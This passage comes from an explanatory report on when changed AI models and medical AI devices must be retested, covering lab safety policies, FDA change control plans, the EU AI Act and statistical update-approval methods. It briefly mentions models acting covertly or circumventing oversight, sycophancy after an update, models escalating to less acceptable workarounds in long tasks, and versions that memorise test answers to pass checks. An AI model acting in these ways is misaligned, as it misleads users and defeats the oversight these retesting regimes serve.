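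The companies' more recent rules rely much more on judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports, which assess the company's models together with its safeguards. When Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months. It can also update its assessment of an individual model between reports, and in May it revised its approach to those updates. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models, so each release would not need its own. This would save a lot of work when releases differ little, but a small but harmful change could go unexamined for months.

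The policy's thresholds cover usage as well as capability. Its threshold for misaligned AI concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously and covertly. A model could therefore cross this threshold with no change to its weights, because more people had given it access to more systems.

Anthropic has also used a fixed model for comparison. The company found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, so in late 2025 it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Because the reference is fixed, a series of small improvements will eventually lead to a new report, even if each is too small to require one by itself.

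Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether its case is good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes two exceptions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board, must approve a report if the decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's model adds to what already exists. An independent third party must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

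OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers new frontier models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if those changes mean that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that new data can reopen an earlier assessment. The framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it, and must have safeguards in place during development for a model that reaches Critical.

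OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them by halting a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring. The committee therefore seems to have some influence, but two requests are little evidence of how it handles ordinary updates.

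In November 2026 OpenAI added reviews for when more people gain access to a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments about safety, supported by evidence. The review before staff use is valuable because a model can do harm inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built better tests and monitoring.

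OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers models the company has deployed externally and some internal deployments where a model might circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

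The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company's internal governance bodies decide whether the risk is acceptable.

All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The code has the most detailed list of triggers for retesting. Companies that build the most capable models must run light evaluations at points they define themselves, based for example on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or access to tools. They must repeat the full risk assessment and update their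 report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, they must do this before releasing it. They must also generally update the report on their most capable models every six months.

| Rules | Trigger for a changed model | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Elapsed time, or significantly higher capability or usage | A Risk Report, or an update on one model | The company, with the board and Trust in some cases |
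| OpenAI | A possible new capability level, a significant change in deployment, or wider access | Capability tests, a review of safeguards and a safety case | Company leaders, though a board committee can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | A further risk assessment | Internal governance bodies |
| EU code of practice | Points set by each company, a material change in risk, or six months for top models | Light evaluations or a full risk assessment | The company, which must report to the EU's AI Office |

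A developer may retest an updated model without publishing a new report on it. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* notes that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. So OpenAI does retest some of its updated models, but a hospital that looked up an earlier model's launch report would find scores for a version it may no longer be able to use.

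### A small fine-tune, a new tool and a longer reasoning budget

Suppose a company has tested and released a general-purpose model. It then considers three changes: fine-tuning the model on 6,000 examples of friendlier answers, giving it a tool that runs programs on the user's computer, and letting it work on a problem for ten hours instead of ten minutes.

| Rule | Small fine-tune | New tool | Longer reasoning |
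|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested version | New test | New test | New test, if the approved version includes the time limit |
| Directive 3000.09, if the system were a weapon | "Appropriate" testing | The same, perhaps with a full trial | "Appropriate" testing |
| Large increase in training compute | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Fixed interval | Tested late | Tested late | Tested late |
| Material gain in capability | Probably missed | Missed unless testers try the tool | Missed unless testers allow ten hours |
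| Move to wider access | Missed if the model is already on release | Missed if the model is already on release | Missed if the model is already on release |
| EU code of practice | Missed if the company thinks the risk hasn't changed | Covered if the risk rises materially | Covered if the risk rises materially |

The fine-tune uses very little training compute. If each example has 500 tokens, the model trains on 3 million tokens. If its original training used 10 trillion, the fine-tune adds about 0.00003%, so a rule that required a fourfold increase in compute would never apply. Rules based on capability can fail for a different reason, because a fine-tune can make a model more likely to behave harmfully without making it more capable, as in Kaplan's experiments with bad medical advice. Google DeepMind's wording would probably not cover such a change, because the model would have no meaningful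 new capabilities.

Customers also fine-tune models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tune in this example uses about a millionth of that threshold. The rule spares small firms a heavy burden, but it means that the original maker tests the model it sold and the customer may test nothing. If the customer builds the model into a high-risk product, a substantial modification of that product may still require a new assessment.

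The new tool doesn't change the model's weights, but it lets mistakes have larger effects. A model that misunderstands a request to tidy up a folder can delete the files if it has the tool, whereas before it could only give bad advice. OpenAI's rules on significant changes in deployment should cover this, as should the EU code, but whether they do in practice depends on the test. If testers only repeat the old benchmark questions, which don't involve the tool, they will get the same scores as before and may conclude that nothing important has changed.

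The longer reasoning budget is easy to overlook because it may be a single number in a settings file. OpenAI's account of its long-running model gives a good reason to test it: persistence helps a model solve difficult problems, but it also creates more opportunities for unwanted actions. If a model has a small, constant probability q of taking an unwanted action at each step, and the steps are independent, then over n steps:

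probability of at least one unwanted action = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance of an unwanted action at each step, is 1 in 10,000, a task of 100 steps has about a 1% chance of at least one unwanted action, and a task of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance. q may also rise during a long task, for example if the model keeps meeting an obstacle and starts trying less acceptable ways around it. A ten-minute test could not show whether this happens. Longer reasoning can also improve behaviour, as it did in Kaplan's tests, so only a test at the new limit can show which effect is larger.

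If OpenAI treated each changed model as a new one that had to start again in research, its review before staff use and release would apply to all three changes. If it simply switched on a feature in a released product, the model would not be moving to a wider group, so this rule alone would not require a review.

### The cost of testing again, and of not testing

If companies had to repeat every test after every change, repairs would take longer. How much this matters depends on the length of the test and on how likely the repair is to go wrong. Suppose the drone's contractor offers an update that should find two more vehicles a day. A new field trial would take 14 days, so waiting for it would cost the army 28 missed vehicles if the update is good. If the update is bad, it will miss 10 more vehicles a day than the old version, and the army will take 30 days to notice, for a total of 300.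 Let b be the probability that the update is bad. If the trial would reliably expose a bad update, the army should wait for it when:

300b > 28(1 − b)

The full trial is worth the wait when b, the chance that the update is bad, is above about 8.5%. Below that, the trial does more harm than good. But if a one-day replay of recorded flights would expose the same fault, the delay would lose only two vehicles, and the replay would be worthwhile at any b above about 0.7%. Quick tests therefore make sense for almost every update, and long trials for the riskier ones. If the army could notice a bad update in three days instead of 30, the full trial would be worth the wait only for an update about as likely to be bad as good.

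This reasoning does not hold for very severe harms. If a change could let a model help someone make a biological weapon, even a tiny b could justify weeks of delay, and the developer cannot reliably estimate b without running the test. Returning to the old version afterwards would not undo the harm.

Retesting rules can also encourage developers to save up their changes for one large release. They then pay for one test instead of several, but users wait longer for each repair, and the changes may interact, as they seem to have done in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

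Thresholds that are too high also cause problems, and vague ones are especially easy to set too high. "Material", "significant" and "substantially" all refer to the size of a change's effect, which nobody knows until it is measured. A developer who expects a small effect may skip the test that would have shown a large one. Triggers based on what the developer did, such as any new weights, tool or reasoning limit, avoid this problem, but they will require tests of many harmless changes, so the tests have to be cheap. The EU code's light evaluations can work this way if companies choose such triggers and do a full assessment when a result is surprising.

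Small changes can also add up. Suppose the army requires a new field trial only when an update lowers the drone's recall by more than two percentage points. If the army compares each version with the one before, five updates that each lower recall by 1.5 points could reduce it from 80% to 72.5% without a new trial. If it instead compares each version with the last one that passed a field trial, the second update will be three points down and require a new trial.

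In an emergency, even the strictest rule lets a developer return to an earlier version that has already passed, because the evidence for that version still exists. It does not let the developer release an untested repair. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o would have complied if the old version had passed and people were still using it in much the same way. The company's edit to the system prompt the night before would not have complied, because it created a new version. A workable rule could allow such a repair immediately, for a few days at most, while the developer tests it.

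## Can an approval cover changes that were described in advance?

When developers first apply for approval, they can also ask for permission to make later changes that they can already predict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed system of this kind. A manufacturer submits a device with a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the tests each one must pass. Once FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

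In 2019, FDA proposed letting an approval cover changes described in advance. The first plans for such changes appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law at the end of 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The details below follow the December 2024 edition, which has the same three parts.

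A hypothetical device shows what a plan can and can't do. Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. FDA has authorised it for adults with diabetes. In its trial, it found 90% of the patients who had the disease (recall, which doctors call sensitivity) and correctly cleared 88% of those who didn't (specificity). The company wants to retrain it on photographs from new hospitals, offer it for children, and let it store and reuse cases that eye specialists have corrected.

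### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and its expected effect on the device. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. For example, "Retrain the model up to twice a year on photographs from the same types of camera, to raise sensitivity" is closer to what FDA wants than "Improve the model", which would be far too vague. The manufacturer must also state whether people or software will implement each change, how often, and whether every device will receive the same change.

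The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data handling, retraining, performance tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and the release of the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from several hospitals. FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces, since small losses in performance can add up over several updates and show only in the comparison with the original.

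If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and abandon the change. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, for example, a corrupted file spoiled the test, but it also gives a manufacturer eager to release an update a reason to look for such a cause.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effects of the changes on one another, and their combined effect. For the retina software, retraining might make the model more sensitive, and supporting a cheaper camera might mean blurrier pictures. Each change could be acceptable alone, but the more sensitive model might classify the blur as disease.

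*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, compares such a plan to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code, "but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The comparison is good, except that FDA doesn't normally see the results before an update goes out. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own records. If it later applies for some other change, it should summarise the updates it has already made, but FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again.

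The manufacturer, which has an interest in the result, therefore judges each update. Independent military testing was meant to end that kind of arrangement. Here, however, FDA has approved the pass marks. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally considered adulterated and misbranded under the law, and FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

### Which changes still need a new submission

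FDA considers three types of change suitable for a plan. The manufacturer may improve measured performance, usually by retraining on new data of the same kind. It may extend the device to new sources of input, such as another make of scanner. It may also make certain changes to how the device is used, for example by adapting it to a group of patients within the population FDA originally authorised.

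All of these changes must keep the device within its intended use. They should generally keep it within its indications for use too, meaning the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. FDA's guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices, four of which appear here.

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim that the device can predict a crisis before it begins |
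| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs as well |

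In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer retrains the model under its plan and then notices that the new model can also predict a crisis. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the plan lists the retraining, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding what the right answer was), and that alone takes the change outside the plan. This strictness makes sense, because a manufacturer who could choose a new standard after collecting the data could make a poor update look good.

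A manufacturer who wants to change the plan itself generally needs a new submission too. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, so that unreviewed updates don't become the standard for other products. The updated version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

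Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 edition includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still requires a submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautiously interprets that edition to mean that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. For the retina software, a plan to retrain the existing model would be much easier to defend than a plan to replace it with whatever model is best next year.

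### Devices that learn continuously

FDA's guidance covers devices that use "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically, and the agency will consider plans that include it. European aviation regulators are less open to this.

FDA gives few details of what it would accept. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates, and it recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. It also expects a plan to distinguish global changes, which every device receives, from local ones, which are specific to a hospital or even a patient. If each clinic's copy of the retina software learned separately, the company would have to explain which local conditions justify a change and how it would monitor many different versions. FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria for a rollback.

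In all four examples in the table, the manufacturer makes a distinct new version and tests it before release. A company with a self-updating device can apply for a plan, but it therefore has little basis for predicting whether the plan will be approved.

### How companies use the plans

Most AI devices on the US market probably have no plan. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of authorised devices grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, and many of these predate the law and the guidance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that even among devices authorised in 2024, only 28 of 168 (16.7%) had a plan.

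Fifteen of those 28 devices were in radiology, 4 in neurology and 3 in anaesthesiology. Radiology suits these plans well because a manufacturer can collect thousands of new scans and test a retrained model on them without involving any patients. US companies made 17 of the devices, and the rest came from abroad, including 3 from Israel and 2 from France.

These figures count authorised plans, which a company may never use, so they don't show how many devices have changed. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The update was made under a plan that FDA authorised with the original device. The developers had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version had to meet the same targets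 for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and perform no more than a set margin worse than the previous version in each subgroup of patients.

The Fibresolve tests combine a fixed standard with a comparison between versions. The standard stays the same across updates, but performance that started well above it can still fall to just meet it. The subgroup comparison makes a sudden fall of that kind less likely.

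Hospitals may find it hard to learn what a plan permits. FDA recommends, but does not require, that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Manufacturers can also leave out trade secrets. The summaries often lack more basic information. Of the 168 devices from 2024, only 73 had summaries that gave the sex of the patients in the data, and only 26 had summaries that gave race or ethnicity. Without this information, a hospital can't tell whether the original test included people like its own patients, or whether a later retraining made the device more suitable for them.

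These omissions concern AI devices in general. Researchers seem to have published counts of the plans but no close examination of their contents, so outsiders don't know how strict the pass marks usually are. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for the plans. They will probably become more common in other countries as a result.

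### Generative devices and changes made by a supplier

A plan covers changes that the manufacturer intends to make, but the manufacturer may not control when a device built on a hosted language model changes. If the retina company used such a model to write its reports, the supplier could update the model without asking, and the company's plan would not cover the update.

In August 2026, FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper isn't guidance and changes no policy. FDA collected comments on it until October 19, including on contracts and technical controls that would help manufacturers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. FDA also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which device manufacturers could cite in their own submissions.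 Innolitics notes that these filings could include a commitment to announce updates. It advises manufacturers to negotiate immediately for such notice and for the right to stay on a fixed version.

Under one approach in the paper, the manufacturer would repeat the original benchmarks after a change, and a predetermined plan could provide for this. But the manufacturer first has to know that something has changed. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under current quality rules a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device may change or drift without any distinct modification. Lenz thinks plans could help, but that the quality rules may also need updating.

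Generative devices also make it harder to apply the rule that a change must stay within the intended use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists uncertainty about the limits of that use among the risks FDA identified. Software that can only output "disease" or "no disease" stays within clear limits after retraining, but a chatbot that explains the result might begin to recommend treatment after an update, even if nobody intended it to.

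### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on sale or into service that meets two conditions:

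- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that documentation to include a detailed description of the predetermined changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

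The exemption mentions only systems that keep learning. A company that retrains a fixed model twice a year would instead rely on the definition, which leaves out changes planned in the first assessment. The company would be wise to keep the same record either way, since it would have to show that it had planned the change.

The Act's wording is broader than FDA's guidance but much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes, and it treats FDA's plans as the most developed model available. It also finds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device regulation. A manufacturer must therefore assess the same update under both laws, and a plan that satisfies the AI Act may not satisfy the device regulation. Nannini and colleagues report that by early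 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on systems whose behaviour changes while they run. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish the technical standards for high-risk systems by the end of 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027. A system already on the market when the duties begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, so a major update could subject an older device to them.

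### The one-third compute criterion

The AI Act has separate rules for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute as an indicative criterion for when such a company becomes a model provider itself. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on a provider's duties, but only for its modification. For example, it must document the new training data, not the data that the original developer used. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

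The criterion doesn't decide whether a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment. Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand eye reports would not make the retina company a model provider, but it could still be a substantial modification of the company's device if it was unplanned and made the reports less accurate. A company that doubled the training of a general-purpose model without changing any high-risk system would become a model provider but have no conformity assessment to repeat.

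### The retina software under both systems

Assume that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply to the retina software and that the company included retraining and memory in its first application in each place.

| Change | Under FDA's rules | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new hospitals' data | No new submission if the company follows its plan | No new assessment if the company stays within what it planned and documented |
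| Use in children | New submission | New assessment |
| Accumulated memory | Possible under a plan, but FDA would have to accept the limits on automatic changes | Exempt if the company determined and documented the changes sufficiently, though the Act doesn't define "sufficiently" |

*Retraining* is the easy case. Suppose eight new hospitals supply photographs. The company trains on those from five and keeps those from the other three for the test. Its plan allows a new version only if the company can be 95% confident that sensitivity is above 87%, three points below the original version's.

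If the test includes 1,000 patients with the disease and the new model detects 905 of them, the lower 95% limit is about 89%, and the model passes. If the test includes only 100 such patients and the model detects 91, its score is slightly higher, but the lower limit falls below 87% and it fails. A rule based only on the score would have accepted both results. Using the lower limit gives the company a reason to run a large test.

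If the new hospitals used a different type of camera, the plan would have to list that change too. Without a plan, the company would probably need a new FDA submission for the retraining, because retraining could significantly affect how well the device works. In the EU, unplanned retraining would require a new assessment only if it affected compliance or changed the intended purpose.

*Use in children* goes beyond FDA's authorisation, which covers only adults. The agency believes most changes to the indications for use would be hard to judge in advance. The company would have a better case if FDA had authorised the device for everyone with diabetes from the start but the training data included few teenagers. Its plan could then cover retraining on data from more teenagers and a later claim of better performance for them, as long as the plan listed that claim. In another of FDA's examples,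 the manufacturer of an ultrasound device authorised for children needs a new submission before advertising better results in some of them, because its plan didn't include that claim.

In the EU, an unplanned extension to children changes the intended purpose and is therefore a substantial modification. The company could plan the extension in the first assessment to avoid this, but it would already need evidence that the software works for children, and with that evidence it could include children in the original purpose.

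### Can a plan cover changes that nobody can list?

*Accumulated memory* is the difficult kind of change. Suppose 40 clinics use the retina software, and specialists at each clinic correct five results a week. The software saves every photograph whose result was corrected and compares new patients with the most similar saved cases. It would gain about 200 cases a week, or more than 10,000 a year. The company can't describe these cases in advance because most of the patients haven't been photographed yet.

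Such a device can get worse even if every saved case is correct. Specialists might record missed disease more diligently than false alarms, so the memory would gradually fill with photographs of diseased eyes and the software would flag more healthy ones. Suppose sensitivity rose from 90% to 94% over a year and specificity fell from 88% to 80%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the disease, the software would miss 6 cases instead of 10, but false alarms would rise from 108 to 180. The change would come from many saved photographs together, without anyone deciding to make it.

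This is a serious argument against relying on advance approval for gradual change. FDA wants a limited number of specific modifications, but the company has thousands of unknown ones. The impact assessment should cover their cumulative effect, but that effect depends on which cases arrive and what the specialists do with them. If an approval covers only changes described in advance, it seems unable to cover this device.

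The reply is that a plan can describe how the memory grows and set limits on the device's performance, without listing each saved case. The retina company's plan might contain these rules:

- The memory accepts only photographs of adults, and only after two specialists agree on the diagnosis.
- It holds at most 5,000 cases, and the software can still report only "disease" or "no disease".
- New cases wait in a queue that the software can't use. Once a month the company adds them to a copy of the memory and tests the software with that copy, using photographs from hospitals that contribute no cases.
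- The company releases the copy only if it can be 95% confident that sensitivity is above 87% and specificity above 85%, with separate minimum scores for each type of camera and each age group.
- If a copy fails, the clinics keep the last one that passed.

The queue matters because it turns continuous change into 12 distinct versions a year, each with a date and a test result. Every clinic uses the same version. If the software used new cases immediately, the company would know only how it had performed at the last test. The fixed minimum scores also keep a slow decline in performance from continuing month after month.

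FDA's suggestion of guardrails for automatic updates gives this idea some support, and the Act's exemption refers to predetermined changes in a system's "performance" as well as in the system itself. A plan that set only a minimum score and allowed any change that met it would be harder to defend. FDA wants to know what will change as well as how good the result will be. This is reasonable because a test can measure only the faults its designers thought of.

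The limits are also only as reliable as the test they are based on, and the monthly score would barely change if the memory made the software miss a rare form of the disease. Testing 12 times a year also gives a bad copy more chances to pass by luck, so the company needs [a statistical policy for the whole series](#), not just for each test. The test photographs will become outdated as cameras and patients change, so monitoring in the clinics is still necessary.

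The reply works best for a device with a narrow task. The retina software has two possible outputs, and two percentages measure most of what matters about them. A general assistant with a memory might draft letters and answer questions about drug doses. Its developer could set minimum scores for both tasks, but people would soon use it for a third that the plan didn't mention.

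## Can a statistical check let in an unlimited series of updates?

If the retina company tested a new copy of its software every month for years, a bad one would probably pass by luck eventually. A regulator could deal with this by approving the company's whole procedure for accepting updates, then letting any version that passed go into service. A predetermined change control plan does part of this, but it also limits which changes the company may make. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied procedures without that limit, assuming that a manufacturer might propose any change, good or bad. FDA's proposal of that year contained no specific design for such a procedure, so they compared several by simulation.

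### How small risks add up

Suppose a test lets a bad update through 5% of the time. If the drone's contractor submits 20 bad updates, each tested independently, the probability that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A stricter test only delays the point at which a bad update is likely to have passed. Sun and colleagues calculate that the probability of at least one passing exceeds one half after 14 bad updates if each has a 5% chance of passing, and after 139 if each has a 0.5% chance.

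Few contractors would submit only bad updates. If one update in ten is bad, the risk of accepting at least one bad update is about 10% over 20 updates and reaches 64% after about 205. But a developer who produces a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, would produce 205 updates in about six weeks.

### Bio-creep and six approval policies

Performance can also decline even when every test result is correct, if each slightly worse version becomes the standard for the next. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug development, where regulators often allow a new drug to be slightly worse than an existing one. The risk is greater for software because companies can update it quickly and cheaply.

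Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated software that, like the retina device, classifies patients as having a disease or not. They counted an update as acceptable if it was at most five percentage points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and better on at least one of them. The table gives sensitivity under six policies in three of their simulations. In the "slow decline", each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In "ups and downs", the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. In "large gains", each proposed model was four points better on both measures than the version in use.

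| Policy | Accepts an update if | Slow decline, final | Ups and downs, final | Large gains, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | Always | Useless | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | It is acceptable compared with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | It is acceptable compared with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
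| BAC | It is acceptable compared with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | The same, but proven improvements add to the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

The Reset policy suffered from bio-creep, accepting about nine updates in the slow-decline simulation and losing about seven points on both measures. Baseline avoided this but did badly in the "ups and downs" simulation, where the original version was so weak that almost any update looked acceptable by comparison. The two policies with error budgets did well in both simulations but adopted large improvements more slowly.

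BAC's budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each test uses some of the budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. Without a window, the budget would gradually run out and the policy would stop accepting even good updates. Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without large losses in performance. They suggested that experts might do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

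Their policies also assume fairly stable conditions. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing, BAC finished with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. The earlier error control works only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) takes up this problem.

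### Using the same test set again

An error budget doesn't help much if the developer can learn the test. Suppose the contractor tries 100 versions of the drone's model on the same 100 vehicles. Each version has a true recall of 80%, and the versions' mistakes are unrelated. The best will probably score close to 90% by luck. The contractor can then try 100 variations on that version and again keep the best. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a test set this way easily leads to overfitting, and they developed methods for reusing one more safely.

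Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of a version that stores the right answer to every case in a known test set and is wrong on everything else. It would pass every test that reused those cases.

People seem to overfit less than this suggests. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used image collections. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but those that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, so years of reuse had done little or no harm to the ranking. An automated search may overfit more, since it can try many more versions and keep whatever scores well.

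The simplest remedy is a fresh test set for every update, which needs a lot of data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the total number of test cases, where T is the number of updates, ε the permitted error in each score and δ the permitted chance that any score is further off than that:

total cases = T × ln(2T/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

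For the retina software, measuring sensitivity once to within three percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 2,000 patients who have the disease. Measuring it for 12 monthly updates would take about 41,000. The formula is cautious, but few eye clinics could supply close to that many patients.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, therefore looked for ways to reuse medical test data. Four of the six researchers worked at FDA. Under their approach, the developer learns only whether each update passed, not its score. Ten updates can then produce at most 1,023 different tests across all possible histories of passes and failures. Dividing a 5% budget equally among these tests would leave each with only about 0.005%, and many good updates would fail. The researchers' improved methods transfer a successful test's share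 of the budget to later tests and account for the usual similarity between successive versions.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested pass-or-fail feedback on an automated search. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest type from map data. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With pass-or-fail feedback and an error budget that covered every possible history, all the accepted changes were real improvements, and the final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

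Such a test gets harder to pass as the search goes on. Their formula shows this for a case with one proposal per round, a test set of 2,000 items, and two versions that differ on 10% of the items. An update must be about 2.2 points better to pass reliably in the first round, and about 7.5 points better in round 200, after ten accepted updates.

### Continual validation, step by step

Testers who can generate test data by computer don't have to reuse it. Sun and colleagues rely on this in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. Their method, continual validation, is for AI agents that analyse a study and decide whether it shows an effect. It limits the agent's false-positive rate, the probability of claiming an effect when there is none. The target is 5%, and each update must meet a stricter limit of 4.52%.

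1. The testers freeze the proposed version, including its model, instructions, tools, code and thresholds.
2. They list scenarios in which there is no real effect, such as a drug trial with 36 volunteers of whom 10% drop out. If the new version uses a kind of information that the existing scenarios don't vary, they add scenarios that do.
3. They simulate new datasets for every scenario, after the freeze, so that nobody could have fitted the version to them.
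4. They run the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same datasets and count the false claims.
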